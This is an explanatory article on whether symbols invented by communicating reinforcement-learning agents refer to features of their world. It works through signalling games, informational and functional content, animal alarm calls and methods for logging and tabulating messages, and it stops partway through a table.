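# Testing whether the symbols that learning agents invent refer to anything in their world

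## Agents that invent symbols, and the question of what the symbols mean

Researchers in emergent communication, a branch of artificial intelligence, study agents that develop their own signals while learning to do a task together. The designers give the agents a channel and a fixed set of symbols, often just numbered items, with no assigned meanings. Any use the symbols end up with is acquired during training. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 publications in the field, all but five of them from 2017 or later. Many of these researchers want to know how to get agents to communicate at all, or how closely the resulting codes resemble human language. A narrower question, once agents do communicate, is whether a particular symbol refers to some feature of their world, such as the location of a goal, and how an outsider could find out.

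### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The training procedure then adjusts the agent's rule for choosing actions so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. Nobody shows the agent the right action in advance. With several agents, the procedure adjusts all their rules over the same period of experience, and in cooperative tasks the agents all receive the same reward.

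*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) presents an influential version of this setup. The agents cannot observe the full state of the environment, meaning its condition at a given moment. Each gets a private observation that depends on the state. At every step, an agent chooses an environment action, which can change the state, and a communication action, which other agents observe but which has no direct effect on the environment or the reward. A message can therefore increase the reward only by leading another agent to act better.

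This makes learning hard because neither side can learn alone. A sender that finds a useful message gets no reward for it unless the receiver already responds suitably, and without that reward, training pushes the sender away from the message. The two eventually form a protocol, which consists of the sender's rule for choosing messages based on observations and the receiver's rule for choosing actions based on messages.

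Foerster and colleagues tested their methods on an old riddle about prisoners and a light switch. Each day a warden takes one prisoner, picked at random, into a room with a switch. The prisoner can see the switch, flip it, and announce that everyone has visited the room. A true announcement earned the team a reward of 1 and a false one −1, and the prisoners could communicate only through the switch. With three prisoners, the agents learned an optimal strategy within about 5,000 episodes (an episode is one play of the task from start to finish). The researchers then sampled 1,000 episodes to work out how the agents used the switch. From the third day, "on" corresponded to one earlier visitor and "off" to two. The switch positions don't resemble numbers, and a prisoner in the room can't see how many others have visited.

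### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest case in 1969, in answer to a puzzle about language. If words have their meaning by convention, and conventions are agreements, then people would have needed a language to make the first agreement. Bertrand Russell had found it absurd to imagine "hitherto speechless elders" meeting to settle what to call a cow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that Lewis took this as a reason to build a theory of convention that needs no agreement, explicit or tacit.

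In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) describes the game that Lewis used. A state is chosen at random. A sender observes the state and sends a signal, or symbol. A receiver observes the symbol but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has exactly one right act. If the receiver chooses it, both players get the same positive payoff; otherwise both get nothing.

Lewis called an arrangement a signalling system if the act always matches the state. With two states and two symbols, there are two such systems, because A can stand for state 1 and B for state 2, or the reverse. Neither is better, since swapping the symbols in both players' rules leaves every payoff unchanged. This symmetry makes the meaning of a symbol in the game purely conventional.

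Players can reach a signalling system with no insight into the game. In one of Skyrms's models, the sender has an urn for each state, with balls of a different colour for each of the two symbols. The receiver has an urn for each symbol, with balls for the two acts. The sender draws from the urn for the current state, and the receiver draws from the urn for the symbol sent. After a success, each player adds a ball of the colour they drew to the same urn, which makes that choice more likely next time. Mathematicians have proved that, for two equally likely states, this process ends in a signalling system with probability one. This result depends heavily on the players sharing a payoff. In *Signaling*, Smaldino (2024) gives aligned interests as the condition under which states and signals can become reliably associated.

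The number of symbols can differ from the number of states. With three states and two symbols, the players can be right at most two thirds of the time, and in Skyrms's simulations one symbol came to stand for one state and the other for the remaining two. With two states and three symbols, the players often kept using two symbols for the same state. So even in a game this simple, an investigator can't assume that symbols and states will match one to one.

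Most reinforcement learning tasks are messier because the agents also move and observe the world themselves. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2018) placed agents on a flat plane with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting the red agent to the blue landmark, and could utter one of 20 symbols at each step. Average reward in testing was −0.392 when the agents could communicate and −0.920 when they could not. The words in the published transcripts, such as GOTO and BLUE, are Mordatch and Abbeel's own interpretations of the symbols, added for readability.

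In the same experiment, agents formed no symbol for a landmark when it was the only one in the environment, because context already made clear which landmark was meant. When the experimenters disabled the communication channel, agents coordinated by looking at a landmark, leading their partner to it or pushing their partner there, depending on what they could observe. Training penalised each utterance, however, and extra reward terms favoured a small vocabulary and messages from which other agents could predict the sender's goal. The tidy vocabulary is therefore weak evidence of what task reward alone would produce.

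### Probability and information in a small case

Suppose a goal is to the left in half of all episodes and to the right in the other half. A half-trained sender sees which side the goal is on and sends the symbol A or B. It sends A in 90% of the left episodes and 30% of the right ones, and B in the rest. Out of 100 episodes, 45 combine left with A, 5 left with B, 15 right with A and 35 right with B.

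A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. The probability of A given left, written P(A|left), is 0.9. It describes the sender's habits. Someone who has just received an A needs the reverse, P(left|A), and Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(s|m) = P(m|s) × P(s) / P(m)

Here s is a state and m is a message. P(s) is the base rate, the probability of the state before any message arrives, and P(s|m) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. Message A occurs in 60 of the 100 episodes, and the state is "left" in 45 of those, so P(left|A) is 0.75. Message B occurs in 40 episodes, and the state is "left" in 5 of those, so P(left|B) is 0.125.

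The base rate strongly affects what can be inferred from a symbol. If the sender's habits stay the same but the goal lies to the left in 90% of episodes, P(left|A) is about 0.96 and P(left|B) about 0.56. Left remains the better guess even after a B, the symbol this sender prefers when the goal is on the right. But B still lowers the probability of left from 0.90 to 0.56, which a person who looked only at the most likely state after each symbol would miss.

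Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss:

H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

In the case with equal base rates, H(S), the uncertainty about the state before any message, is 1 bit. An A leaves odds of 75 to 25, or 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and a B leaves 0.54 bits. Weighting these by how often each symbol occurs (60% and 40%) gives an average of 0.70 bits. Knowing the message therefore reduces uncertainty about the state by an average of 0.30 bits, which is the mutual information between state and message. It would be 1 bit for a perfect sender and 0 for one that ignored the goal.

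Mutual information does not measure success. Skyrms distinguishes the information a signal carries about the state from the information it carries about the receiver's act, and points out that both can be at their maximum while the receiver does the wrong thing every time. Each symbol then goes with exactly one state and one act, but the act is wrong for that state, so neither agent is rewarded.

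### The scout and the driver

The following setting is simple enough to analyze fully and close enough to real experiments for the analysis to be useful. A goal lies in one of four sectors, north, east, south or west, each with probability 1/4. A scout sees which sector the goal is in and can send a driver one of four symbols, A, B, C or D. The driver cannot see the goal but has to reach it. Both agents receive the same reward if the driver gets there.

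Four equally likely sectors amount to 2 bits of uncertainty, and one symbol out of four can carry at most 2 bits, so a single symbol is just enough to identify the sector. If the driver picks a sector after receiving one symbol, this is Lewis's game with four states, and all 24 one-to-one pairings of symbols with sectors earn full reward. If the driver instead travels over many steps and the scout sends a symbol at each step, the scout could keep repeating a name for the sector, or it could send something closer to steering instructions, changing the symbol as the driver turns.

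Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, trained agents on a task of this second kind. A simulated aerial observer saw which of four sectors held the goal, and a ground vehicle that could sense the goal only within 0.7 metres had to drive to it. The observer could send one of four symbols at each decision. Over 25 training runs, each starting from its own random point, the pairs succeeded 98.3% of the time. A scripted driver that received no messages and guessed a sector succeeded 24.2% of the time, so the messages clearly helped.

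The meaning of the symbols is less clear. Chauhan and Bera fitted a decoder to each run to guess the sector from the symbol. It was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for always guessing the most common sector. That baseline is well above 25% because the four sectors were not equally common. A pair of agents can therefore almost never fail at its task while using symbols that identify sectors rather poorly. The symbols tracked the direction in which the vehicle had to steer about as closely as they tracked the sector, and Chauhan and Bera describe the code as a mixture of both.

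### Why a high reward leaves the meaning open

Reward depends on what the agents do, and many different codes lead to the same behaviour. The scout's messages are ambiguous in a second way, beyond the 24 interchangeable pairings. If the driver always starts at the centre, facing north, then "the goal is in the east" and "turn right" fit the same opening messages, and even a perfect score is no evidence for one reading over the other.

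Agents can also succeed by using features that nobody had in mind. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe a game in which a sender sees two photographs, say a dog and a car, and sends one symbol to help a receiver pick out the target. The photographs came from about 500 categories of object, so the symbols could have been words for kinds of things. But when Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni gave trained agents patches of random noise instead of photographs, the agents did nearly as well. Noise contains no dogs or cars, so the symbols probably carried comparisons of shallow visual properties. Lazaridou and Baroni remark that agents comparing brightness in parts of the two images might need as few as two symbols.

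Sometimes the symbols hardly affect the score. In another of Chauhan and Bera's tasks, two simulated humanoids carried a box by fixed handles, and only one could see the target zone. Pairs with a learned channel succeeded every time, and pairs with no channel succeeded 99.9% of the time, because the movement of the second humanoid's own body already reflected where the first was heading. Lazaridou and Baroni's survey includes agents that exchanged information through the number of turns they took before ending the game, regardless of which symbols they sent.

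Someone who only wants the vehicle to arrive need not worry about this, but others need to know what the symbols mean. Researchers who use simulated agents to study how language could have arisen cannot say much about words until they know whether the agents have any. Engineers need to know for practical reasons. *SANEmerg* (2026), a proposal for networks of AI agents, starts with agents that have no predefined language and must develop a signalling convention themselves. Whoever monitors such a network will have logs of symbols without a key. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) presents an algorithm for extracting rules from such messages. People who work alongside the agents would also need the key, to send messages as well as read them. Lazaridou and Baroni cite an experiment, involving no language, in which machines trained with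 other machines did not transfer easily to working with human partners. They expect invented codes to raise the same difficulty.

To work out what invented symbols mean, an investigator first decides what would count as a symbol referring to something. The investigator then records messages together with the states that prompted them, scores how far each symbol narrows down the state, and separates features that tend to occur together. The next steps are to check that the receiver actually uses the information the symbol carries and to repeat the work across training runs, since another run may well produce a different code. Finally, the investigator describes the symbols' meanings in words.

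## What it would take for a symbol to refer

Suppose the scout has a faulty sensor that always identifies northern, southern and western goals correctly but registers one in four eastern goals as northern. The scout sends A when the goal looks northern, B when it looks eastern, C for south and D for west. Over 400 episodes, with 100 goals in each sector, it sends A 125 times, 100 with the goal in the north and 25 with the goal in the east. It sends B 75 times, always with the goal in the east. The driver goes north on A, east on B, south on C and west on D, and so reaches the goal in 375 episodes.

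Whether A refers to the north depends on the standard for reference. Philosophers and biologists have proposed several standards, which give different answers about A even when applied to the same counts.

### Certainty, or any change in probability

The strictest standard comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske. In 1981 he proposed that a signal m has the content that the world is in state s only if P(s|m) is 1 and the base rate P(s) is lower, as Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) explain in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*. B meets this standard for "east". A fails it for "north", because P(north|A) is 100/125, or 0.8.

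Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* (2014) gives two of Dretske's reasons for requiring that a signal make a fact's probability 1, rather than 0.8 or even 0.99. First, if one event carries the information that a second has occurred, and the second carries the information that a third has, then the first should carry the information about the third. Second, a signal that carries two pieces of information separately should carry them jointly. Any threshold below 1 breaks both rules. A chain of two links that are each 90% reliable may be only 81% reliable, and a signal that makes each of two facts 90% probable may make the pair only 80% probable.

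But few signals qualify. Stegmann (2018), in *The Content of Animal Signals*, reports that most commentators think such strict relations rarely hold in nature. They will be rare among trained agents too, since many training methods leave some randomness in the agents' choices. We also can't establish from a finite log that a probability is exactly 1.

Skyrms drops the demand for certainty. On his account a signal carries information if it changes the probability of any state, and its content is the full list of changes, each measured as

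log₂(P(s|m) / P(s))

An entry is positive if the signal makes the state more likely, negative if less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. Skyrms's example has four equally likely states and a signal that leaves only the second one possible. The probability of that state rises from 1/4 to 1, a ratio of 4, so its entry is log₂ 4 = 2. The other three probabilities fall to zero, for which he writes −∞. The content is ⟨−∞, 2, −∞, −∞⟩. With the sectors in the order north, east, south, west, this is also the vector for B.

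For A, the ratio is 0.8/0.25 for north and 0.2/0.25 for east, which gives ⟨1.68, −0.32, −∞, −∞⟩. A vector need not rule out any state. In Birch's example, ⟨1.0, 0.26, −1.32, −1.32⟩, if the four states start out equally likely, their posteriors are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The signal favours the first state and slightly favours the second, but all four remain possible.

Skyrms turns a vector into a proposition by listing every state that the signal leaves possible, joined by "or". B then has the content "the goal is in the east", and A has the content "the goal is in the north or the east". The second result is odd, because A makes an eastern goal less likely. That information is in the vector but not in the proposition. In Birch's example, the proposition rules nothing out, since it covers all four states.

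Shea and colleagues list the posteriors, which makes B ⟨0, 1, 0, 0⟩ and A ⟨0.8, 0.2, 0, 0⟩. Their version is easier to read, but if the scout sent A at random, A would still get a nonzero vector, ⟨0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25⟩. They therefore have to stipulate that a signal that changes no probabilities has no content. Skyrms's version gives such a signal a row of zeros.

Isaac (2018), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, defends Skyrms's vector as a complete account of natural meaning, the sense in which dark clouds mean rain. Natural meaning requires only stable correlations, not convention or purpose, so it is easy to test for but also very common. Stegmann objects that a vervet monkey's eagle call changes the probability of many things besides an approaching eagle, such as the caller having stopped foraging and the eagle's hunt failing. Yet biologists who say what the call means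 have only the eagle in mind. Similarly, A raises the probability of a northern goal, of a certain pattern in the scout's sensor and of a northward drive. Correlation alone gives no reason to choose one of these as A's referent.

### Naming a state and directing an act

Skyrms distinguishes information about the state from information about the receiver's act, and the same formula measures both. The driver goes east whenever the signal is B, and in 75 of the 400 episodes overall, so B's entry for that act is log₂(1/0.1875), or about 2.4. B's entry for an eastern goal is lower, at 2, because the goal lies east more often than the driver goes there.

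Large entries of both kinds do not guarantee that the signal is useful. If the scout has a perfect sensor but the driver always goes to the next sector clockwise, it drives east when the goal is in the north. Each symbol still identifies one sector and one act with certainty, and every entry that isn't −∞ is 2, but the driver never arrives. Skyrms says it seems natural to deny that information has been successfully transmitted in such a case. His criterion for perfect transmission is that the receiver acts just as it would if it knew the state directly. An investigator can check this from behaviour, without asking what either player intends or believes, but a record of states and symbols alone isn't enough.

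The two kinds of information correspond to two ways of reading a symbol. Franke, in *An adaptationist criterion for signal meaning*, recalls that Lewis gave signals an indicative meaning, the set of states in which the sender uses them, and an imperative meaning, the set of acts they trigger. If the sensor is perfect and the driver is sensible, we can read A as "the goal is in the north" or as "go north", and the log supports both readings equally.

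Some signals have only the second kind of meaning, in that they coordinate acts without tracking any fact. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms*, gives the example of a cox calling the stroke for two rowers. The cox knows nothing that the rowers don't, and it doesn't matter when they pull as long as they pull together. If one of the rowers calls the stroke instead, that rower does know something the other doesn't, which is when the caller intends to pull. A theorist could treat that intention as a state that the call reports, but the call still serves to coordinate the rowers. Godfrey-Smith suspects that this description hides the difference between tracking facts and coordinating acts.

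An agent's invented symbols will often predict what it will do next, so an investigator who lists "the sender's next move" among the states a symbol might refer to will find symbols that seem to name it. The correlation may be real even if the symbols only coordinate the two agents' actions.

### Functional content

Shea and colleagues keep the notion of informational content, which depends only on the base rates and the sender's rule, and add functional content. A signal's functional content consists of the states that explain why the sender and receiver keep using the signal as they do, and it also depends on the receiver's behaviour and the payoffs.

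Their definition first requires that some selection process, such as evolution or learning, maintains the system at an equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing its own rule alone. The receiver must also respond to the signal differently from at least one other available signal. The calculation then starts from a baseline: what each player would earn on average if the receiver ignored all signals and always performed whichever single act was best overall. For each state, the investigator works out how far the players' payoffs exceed their baselines when the sender uses the signal. If either player fails to beat its baseline, the state gets zero. Otherwise it gets the smaller of the two gains, written d(s,m), averaged over the receiver's acts if its response varies. Weighting the gains by the posteriors and dividing by their total gives entries that sum to 1:

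F(s|m) = P(s|m) × d(s,m) / Σ P(s′|m) × d(s′,m)

In the scout's game, both agents receive a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and a driver that ignored the symbols would average 0.25. When the driver sees A, it goes north. It receives 1 if the goal is there, which is 0.75 above the baseline, and 0 if the goal is in the east. The functional vector for A is therefore ⟨1, 0, 0, 0⟩, and A means "north" even though the goal is in the east for a fifth of its uses.

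This verdict depends on the equilibrium condition. The scout can't tell the misread eastern goals from northern ones, so it has no better rule. If the same 25 messages had been sent before training finished, the scout could still improve, and strictly speaking none of its symbols would have functional content yet.

Functional content can also vary while the sender's behaviour stays the same. In one of the paper's cases, a partial pooling equilibrium, the sender uses one signal for two states. There are three equally likely states, each with one right act worth 1. The sender sends M1 in states 1 and 2, and either M2 or M3 in state 3. After receiving M1, the receiver performs act 1 with probability y and act 2 otherwise. The informational content of M1 is ⟨0.5, 0.5, 0⟩ whatever y is.

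With M1 the players earn y on average in state 1 and 1 − y in state 2, so their gains over the baseline of 1/3 are y − 1/3 and 2/3 − y. Dividing each gain by their sum, 1/3, gives the functional vector ⟨3y − 1, 2 − 3y, 0⟩ for y between 1/3 and 2/3. If the receiver splits its acts evenly (y = 1/2), M1 means states 1 and 2 equally. At y = 0.6 the vector is ⟨0.8, 0.2, 0⟩. From y = 2/3 upwards, state 2 no longer yields a gain, and M1 means state 1 alone, although the sender still uses it just as often in state 2.

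In a second case, a small difference in payoff changes the meaning assigned to a signal. The players again have three equally likely states but only two signals. The sender uses M1 for states 1 and 2, and the receiver's response earns both players 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. The best they could do without signals is also 4, so state 2 contributes nothing and M1 means state 1. If the response earned 4.1 in state 2, the vector would be roughly ⟨0.97, 0.03, 0⟩, and the summary in words would change from "state 1" to "state 1 or state 2". The vector is safer to report because it barely changes.

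Because its entries always sum to 1, the vector also doesn't show how much the signal improves the success rate. Chauhan and Bera's box-carrying pairs did almost as well without a channel as with one. If their success rate without the channel is the baseline, any functional content is based on a gain of a tenth of a percentage point, yet the vector would look the same if success depended entirely on the signal. Investigators should report the size of the gain alongside the vector.

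### Signals that can be false

A word can keep its meaning when it is used falsely, which a purely statistical account of meaning has trouble explaining. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* imagines someone who says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the fifth time, the same proportions as the scout's A. A child might conclude that "dog" means a dog with probability 0.8 and a tree with probability 0.2, or that it means a dog and the speaker is wrong a fifth of the time.

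Birch shows that Skyrms's account allows only the first conclusion. A's content excludes the east only if P(east|A) is zero, which means that the scout never sends A when the goal is in the east. If the scout did so even once by mistake, A's content would no longer exclude the east, so the signal would not be false. On this account, therefore, no signal can have false content.

Functional content can be false. In an example from Shea and colleagues, male animals are of high or low quality, and females want to mate only with high-quality males. Mating is worth 2 to any male. It is worth 2 to the female if the male is of high quality and 0 if he isn't. Not mating is worth 1 to each. Males can send a signal, which lowers a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2. At one equilibrium, every high-quality male and some low-quality males send the signal, and females accept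 half of the males who send it.

The informational content of this signal is ⟨0.5, 0.5⟩, which rules out neither kind of male. A female's baseline payoff is 1, and she averages 1.5 when the sender is of high quality and 0.5 when he is of low quality. Both sides gain only in the high-quality state, so the functional content is ⟨1, 0⟩, or "high quality", and the signal is false when a low-quality male sends it. Shea and colleagues call this deception if the female then mates with him, and attempted deception if she refuses.

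Agents that share a reward gain nothing by deceiving each other, but they do make errors. An investigator can call the 25 misplaced As errors only if the account of reference allows a symbol to have false content.

Birch's own repair stays closer to Skyrms. He defines a separating equilibrium as one where each state has its own signal, used only in that state. A signal's content is then the information it would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the actual situation. He applies this to the Philip Sidney game, a model in which a needy or healthy individual can signal to a relative, who may donate water. Signalling and donating both reduce the individual's own fitness, and water helps a needy recipient more than a healthy one. At some equilibria, needy senders always signal and healthy ones sometimes do. For biologically plausible sizes of these losses and degrees of relatedness,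 the nearest separating equilibrium is usually one where only the needy signal. The signal then means "I am needy", and is false when a healthy sender uses it.

The scout's game has no separating equilibrium while the sensor is faulty, but Birch also counts equilibria that a small change to the game would create. Fixing the sensor would create one in which A occurs only with northern goals, so A means "north" on his account too.

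Using the nearest separating equilibrium can give strange results, however. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, return to the partial pooling case, where the sender uses M1 for states 1 and 2, and both M2 and M3 for state 3. Suppose the sender favours M3 over M2 by 51% to 49% in state 3, and the receiver favours act 1 over act 2 by the same margin when it gets M1. The nearest separating equilibrium then pairs M2 with state 2, so on Birch's account M2 would mean state 2, even though no sender has ever used it in that state.

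Skyrms and Barrett prefer to take a signal's content from situations where sender and receiver have the same interests. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of *Photinus* females and eat the males that respond. The flash gets its meaning, "*Photinus* female ready to mate", from encounters between *Photinus* fireflies, and *Photuris* females use it falsely. Much as Birch does, Skyrms and Barrett take the content of behaviour that falls slightly short of an equilibrium in a game of common interest from that equilibrium. This covers the scout, whose code is close to perfect, but they offer no content for codes far from any equilibrium.

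In *Deception as Cooperation* (2019), Martínez questions whether anyone should judge signals one at a time. Skyrms calls a signal misleading if it raises the probability of a state that doesn't obtain or lowers the probability of the one that does, and deceptive if the sender also benefits. In Skyrms's main example, the sender uses one signal for two states, and the receiver responds to it with an act that earns the receiver 8 and the sender 10 in either state. If the receiver knew the state, it would earn 10 and the sender would get only 2. Shea and colleagues count this as withholding information rather than deceiving, because the signal's content, "state 1 or state 2", is true every time.

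Martínez treats the two players as joint managers of a channel that turns states into acts, and works out the best compromises between their interests. At the midpoint of these compromises, the sender averages 7.33 and the receiver 9.33, each halfway between the most and the least it gets from them. One code that achieves this includes a signal that accompanies state 1 in 70% of its uses and state 2 in the rest. Using the signal in state 2 lowers the probability of the true state from 0.33 to 0.30 and benefits the sender, so it is deceptive by Skyrms's definition. An investigator who examined only that signal would misunderstand the code, which balances the two players' interests evenly.

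A high rate of false uses doesn't show that a symbol fails to refer, either. Martínez's earlier paper, *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (2015), presents games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without undermining the transfer of information. So there is no general percentage of false uses beyond which a symbol stops referring.

All of these verdicts depend on how the investigator divides the world into states. Birch points out that vervets sometimes give their leopard call on seeing a cheetah. Those calls are false if leopards and cheetahs are different states, but true if "large cat" is a single state. Likewise, an investigator who merged the north and east sectors would find that A is never wrong. Birch has no solution to this problem, but he mentions the option of treating two states as the same if they give identical payoffs whatever the players do. He worries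 that payoffs in nature vary too finely for this to work. It is more promising for artificial agents, whose reward is a known formula. In the scout's game, it treats north and east as different states because driving north succeeds in one and fails in the other.

### Functional reference in animal calls

Biologists needed a workable test of reference long before anyone trained agents to communicate. Birch recounts that vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and that nearby vervets take evasive action suited to the predator. Biologists describe such calls as functionally referential, meaning that they work as if they named something, whatever may be going on in the caller's mind. Traditionally, a call had to pass two tests to be described this way.

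A call passes the production test if only a narrow class of things sets it off. Researchers check this by noting what is happening when animals call, or by showing them model predators. To pass the perception test, the call alone must be enough for listeners to respond appropriately. Researchers play a recording from a hidden loudspeaker when no predator is around, because otherwise the listeners might see the predator themselves or copy the caller's flight. In experiments that Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler published in 1980, vervets on the ground tended to run up into trees when they heard leopard calls, look up when they heard eagle calls and look down when they heard snake calls.

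Both tests also apply to artificial agents. Counting the As and Bs is a production test, and feeding the driver an A when the goal is in the south would be a perception test. A later section describes tests of this second kind.

The tests can disagree. Skyrms and Barrett describe experiments in which capuchin monkeys approached platforms baited with pieces of banana. Low-ranking monkeys gave urgent calls of the sort they use for predators on the ground, and nearby dominant monkeys fled in response about 40% of the time. When the trick worked, the caller fed better about 70% of the time. Bananas therefore also elicit the call, which counts against it in the production test. But the trick works only because listeners treat the call as a predator alarm. Skyrms and Barrett add that in some species most alarm calls are false. If the production test required a near-perfect match, these calls would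 not count as referring to predators, and there would be no basis for calling any of them false.

In 2012 Brandon Wheeler and Julia Fischer called functional reference a promising paradigm whose time had passed. They argued that listeners use context to interpret calls, even calls that many different events elicit, so the special category obscures how animals get meaning from signals in general. Shea and colleagues note that the philosopher Andrea Scarantino responded with versions of both criteria that take context into account. Researchers also disagree about what happens inside the listener. Stegmann reports that some speak of information only if a call evokes a thought or mental image, and not if it triggers a reflex. Playback experiments can't easily distinguish the two, because a reflex and a thought of a leopard may both send a monkey up a tree.

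Context also matters for learned codes. A driver may respond to A one way at the start of an episode and another way when it is already next to a wall. Playing A back in only one situation would miss this difference.

### Stating the standard in advance

In practice an investigator has three claims to choose from, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the symbol correlates with a feature of the state. A log of states and messages can support this claim, and it is enough for someone who only wants to infer the state from intercepted messages. Chauhan and Bera's decoder guessed the sector with modest success, which is evidence of this kind.

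The next claim is that the receiver also uses the symbol to act in a way that suits that feature. Testing this requires experiments on the receiver, because a symbol it ignores can correlate with the state as well as one it uses. Anyone who wants to send the driver their own messages needs to know at least whether this claim is true.

The strongest claim is that the correlation explains why the agents keep using the symbol. To support it, an investigator must know the rewards in each state, compare them with what the agents could achieve without messages, and show that training has settled. Franke proposes a historical version, in which a signal means a state if the sender uses it in that state, that use evolved because of how receivers respond, and the response evolved because of that use. Biologists must reconstruct this history for fireflies, but experimenters can trace it in trained agents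 by saving copies throughout training. An investigator needs a claim this strong, or a repair like Birch's, to say that the scout is mistaken when it sends A for an eastern goal.

Investigators have to set the standard for reference, the list of states and their base rates before they see the results. If they pick the standard afterwards, they can nearly always find one that gives the answer they hoped for. Depending on the standard, the same 400 episodes can support the conclusion that A means "north", that it means "north or east", or, if only certainty about a single sector counts, that it refers to no sector.

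## Recording messages and estimating the states behind each symbol

All three claims depend on P(s|m), which an investigator estimates by running the agents, counting how often state s occurs with message m, and dividing by the total count of m. Most mistakes come from recording the wrong thing or trusting counts that are too small.

### Making the log

The investigator first stops training and keeps the agents' parameters fixed during the recording, because otherwise the code could drift. If symbols A and B swapped uses halfway through the log, the pooled counts would make both look vague even though the sender was precise throughout. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of agents that each had to tell the other a private state, one of three, by sending one of seven tokens at each step. For the analysis, they froze the parameters and ran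 10,000 held-out episodes.

Researchers have to fix the list of features in advance, as they do the standard for reference. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, took their list from an existing data set. Their agents saw several photographs of faces, and one agent sent a symbol to help another pick out the target. After training, the researchers ran 100,000 interactions on unseen photographs and tabulated the symbols against attributes that people had already annotated, such as "smiling" or "wearing hat". The agents never saw these labels. With a fixed list, a symbol that corresponded to something the annotators ignored would look meaningless. The symbols also occurred with bundles of attributes (one with smiling, youth and blond hair), and separating those attributes requires further tests,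 described in a later section.

Next, the investigator chooses how to sample states. If the task generates them as usual, the log reflects the base rates that the agents face. The investigator can instead set the states by hand, so that rare ones get as many episodes as common ones. Kajić, Aygün and Precup did this in *Learning to cooperate*, where a sender guided a receiver to a goal in a 5-by-5 grid. They placed the goal at every possible location and recorded the sender's message for each. When few messages were available, one message often covered a whole region, such as everything to the left of the centre. This procedure maps the sender's rule, P(m|s), but the investigator still needs base rates to work out where the goal probably is from a message. If a message covers six locations and all goal locations are equally likely, each of the six has probability 1/6.

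A trained sender usually gives each symbol some probability. Its messages can be sampled from those probabilities or chosen greedily, which means always using the most probable symbol. Kajić and colleagues logged greedy messages, although their agents had made some random choices during training. The log should use whichever rule the agents will follow in practice, because the two rules can give quite different tables.

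Each row of the log should pair a message with the state at the moment the sender chose it. In Wu and Xiao's task, as in many others, the partner receives a message one step later, so a log of what each agent sees at each step would pair messages with the wrong state whenever the state had changed in between. The state should also come from the simulator rather than the sender's input. Wu and Xiao's agents saw their private state only at the first step and had to remember it, so their later inputs did not include it.

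If noise can change a message in transit, the log should record both the symbol the sender chose and the symbol the receiver got. When Wu and Xiao replaced a quarter of the symbols at random, a simple classifier identified the chosen symbol from the sender's internal memory every time, but the received symbol only 74.7% of the time.

The log should also include failed episodes. The scout with the faulty sensor failed in 25 of its 400 episodes, always after sending A for an eastern goal. If an investigator kept only the successes, the estimate of P(north|A) would rise from 0.8 to 1, hiding the only ambiguity in the code.

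### From counts to probabilities

Suppose another scout sends one symbol at the start of each episode, and 1,000 independent episodes give the counts below. The numbers in brackets are estimates of P(s|m), calculated by dividing each count by its row total.

| Symbol | North | East | South | West | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360 (0.900) | 30 (0.075) | 10 (0.025) | 0 (0) | 400 |
| B | 20 (0.067) | 240 (0.800) | 20 (0.067) | 20 (0.067) | 300 |
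| C | 10 (0.067) | 15 (0.100) | 85 (0.567) | 40 (0.267) | 150 |
| D | 10 (0.067) | 15 (0.100) | 85 (0.567) | 40 (0.267) | 150 |
| All | 400 (0.400) | 300 (0.300) | 200 (0.200) | 100 (0.100) | 1,000 |

The bottom row gives the base rates. An A raises the probability of a northern goal from 0.40 to 0.90, and a B raises that of an eastern goal from 0.30 to 0.80. C and D have identical rows, so they are synonyms with respect to sector. They might still differ in something missing from the log, such as the distance to the goal.

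West has no symbol of its own. A western goal is most likely after a C or a D, with probability 0.27, but a southern goal is then more than twice as likely. C still carries information about the west, because it multiplies the probability of a western goal by 2.7, nearly the same factor as for a southern goal (2.8).

Dividing the counts by the column totals instead gives P(m|s), which is how often the scout sends each symbol for a given goal. P(m|s) is easy to confuse with P(s|m), especially since P(A|north) and P(north|A) are both 0.90, because the log contains 400 As and 400 northern goals. But the two can differ widely. The scout sends C or D for 80% of western goals, yet only 27% of the Cs and Ds accompany a western goal. An investigator who read down the west column might conclude that C and D are both symbols for west.

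Greedy messages would have produced a different table. If the scout sees only the sector and its messages vary only because they are sampled, then under greedy selection it would send A for every northern goal and B for every eastern one, and P(north|A) would be 1. C and D are synonyms in the sampled messages, but if the scout very slightly preferred C for southern goals and D for western ones, greedy selection would make each a perfect name for one sector.

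### The same sender with different base rates

Bayes' rule converts the scout's habits, read from the columns, into posteriors for any other base rates. Suppose north and west exchange base rates, so that 40% of goals lie in the west and 10% in the north. The scout still sends C for 40% of western goals, so episodes with both a western goal and C make up 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of all episodes. C now occurs in 0.2625 of episodes, so P(west|C) is 0.16/0.2625, or 0.61.

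| Base rates (north, east, south, west) | P(north given A) | P(south given C) | P(west given C) |
|---|---|---|---|
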